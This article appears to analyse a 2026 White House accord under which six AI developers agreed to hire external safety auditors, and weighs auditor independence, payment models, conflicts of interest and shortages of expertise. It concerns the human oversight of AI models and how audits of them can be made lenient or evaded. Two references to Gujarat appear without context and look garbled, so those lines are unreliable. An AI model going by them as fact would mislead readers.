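An auditor with good access may still write a lenient report to keep a client. This matters now in the United States, where six AI companies are about to choose their own auditors.

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord has four parts. The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

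The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a December 3 meeting with officials. The list comes from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
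|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have promised to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to object to a weak standard before the company adopts it. But the company could also write a standard it already meets and ask the auditor only to confirm that it does. The auditor's report might then be accurate but reveal very little about the danger.

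Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The board's promise is also weaker than the others. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What audit firms want

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that assesses cybersecurity and AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other hired a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. A developer could also limit the audit to its safest products, and customers might mistake a favourable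 report for approval of everything the developer sells.

Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business relationships and methods, and have their own work independently checked. Desai also wants reports to state what the auditors didn't examine. These requests are sensible, but Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if such rules became standard.

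Another auditor states the commercial interest explicitly. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and also stops careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. The public's interest and the auditors' may coincide here, since low fees also put careful auditors at a disadvantage in Gujarat.

Strict qualifications could also keep out people with the most relevant skills. Accounting and security firms know how to document evidence and manage conflicts, but may know little about how to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Small research groups often have the opposite strengths. Desai agrees that AI audits need both kinds of expertise.

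### Who should choose and pay?

None of the audit firms' requests would stop a company from choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings. They don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work, and they call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Their two highest levels of assurance would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

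Other industries limit the share of an auditor's yearly fees that can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI. A firm that earned all its income equally from the six signatories would get almost 17% from each. It would need other clients, or regulators would have to set a higher limit.

The Gujarat reforms suggest a stronger remedy. The companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a level 2 audit of all six companies would cost roughly $6 million or more, which they could easily afford. Illinois legislators could have required something similar but left the choice of auditor to developers. A common fund could still fail if the companies gained influence over the independent body, or if that body chose auditors who didn't understand the technology.

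Auditors who aren't paid by AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies, but its staff have other connections to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies, while others in the field reply that the field has always been small.

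Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such ties, and staff to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. They also want an official body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work is poor. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

### Time, secrecy and too few auditors

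Better audits take up staff time that could go into safety work. Hundreds of people contributed information to Anthropic's first sabotage report, and an embedded assessor would need employees' help all year. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden.

Audits can also delay a release. If a developer must wait several months for a level 2 audit, it may fall behind competitors that don't wait. If it releases the model without waiting, the company may have replaced that model by the time the audit is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, and using automated checks for systems that change daily. An auditor's approval would lapse when an important assumption behind it stopped being true.

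Auditors who work for several developers could carry confidential ideas from one to another. Having them work on the developer's premises and limiting what they can take away both make leaks less likely. Developers may also fear that auditors will find evidence of wrongdoing that a court could later demand. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but protecting developers would be harder to justify because it could shield negligence.

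The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model. Many people with these skills work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of their own company but let them contribute as specialists if they disclosed their shares. Stricter rules would make auditors more independent but leave fewer people eligible to do the work.

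The six signatories are now looking for auditors in this small field, with a deadline of December 31. A company that can't find a qualified auditor in time could still keep its promise by hiring someone else, because the accord doesn't define "qualified".
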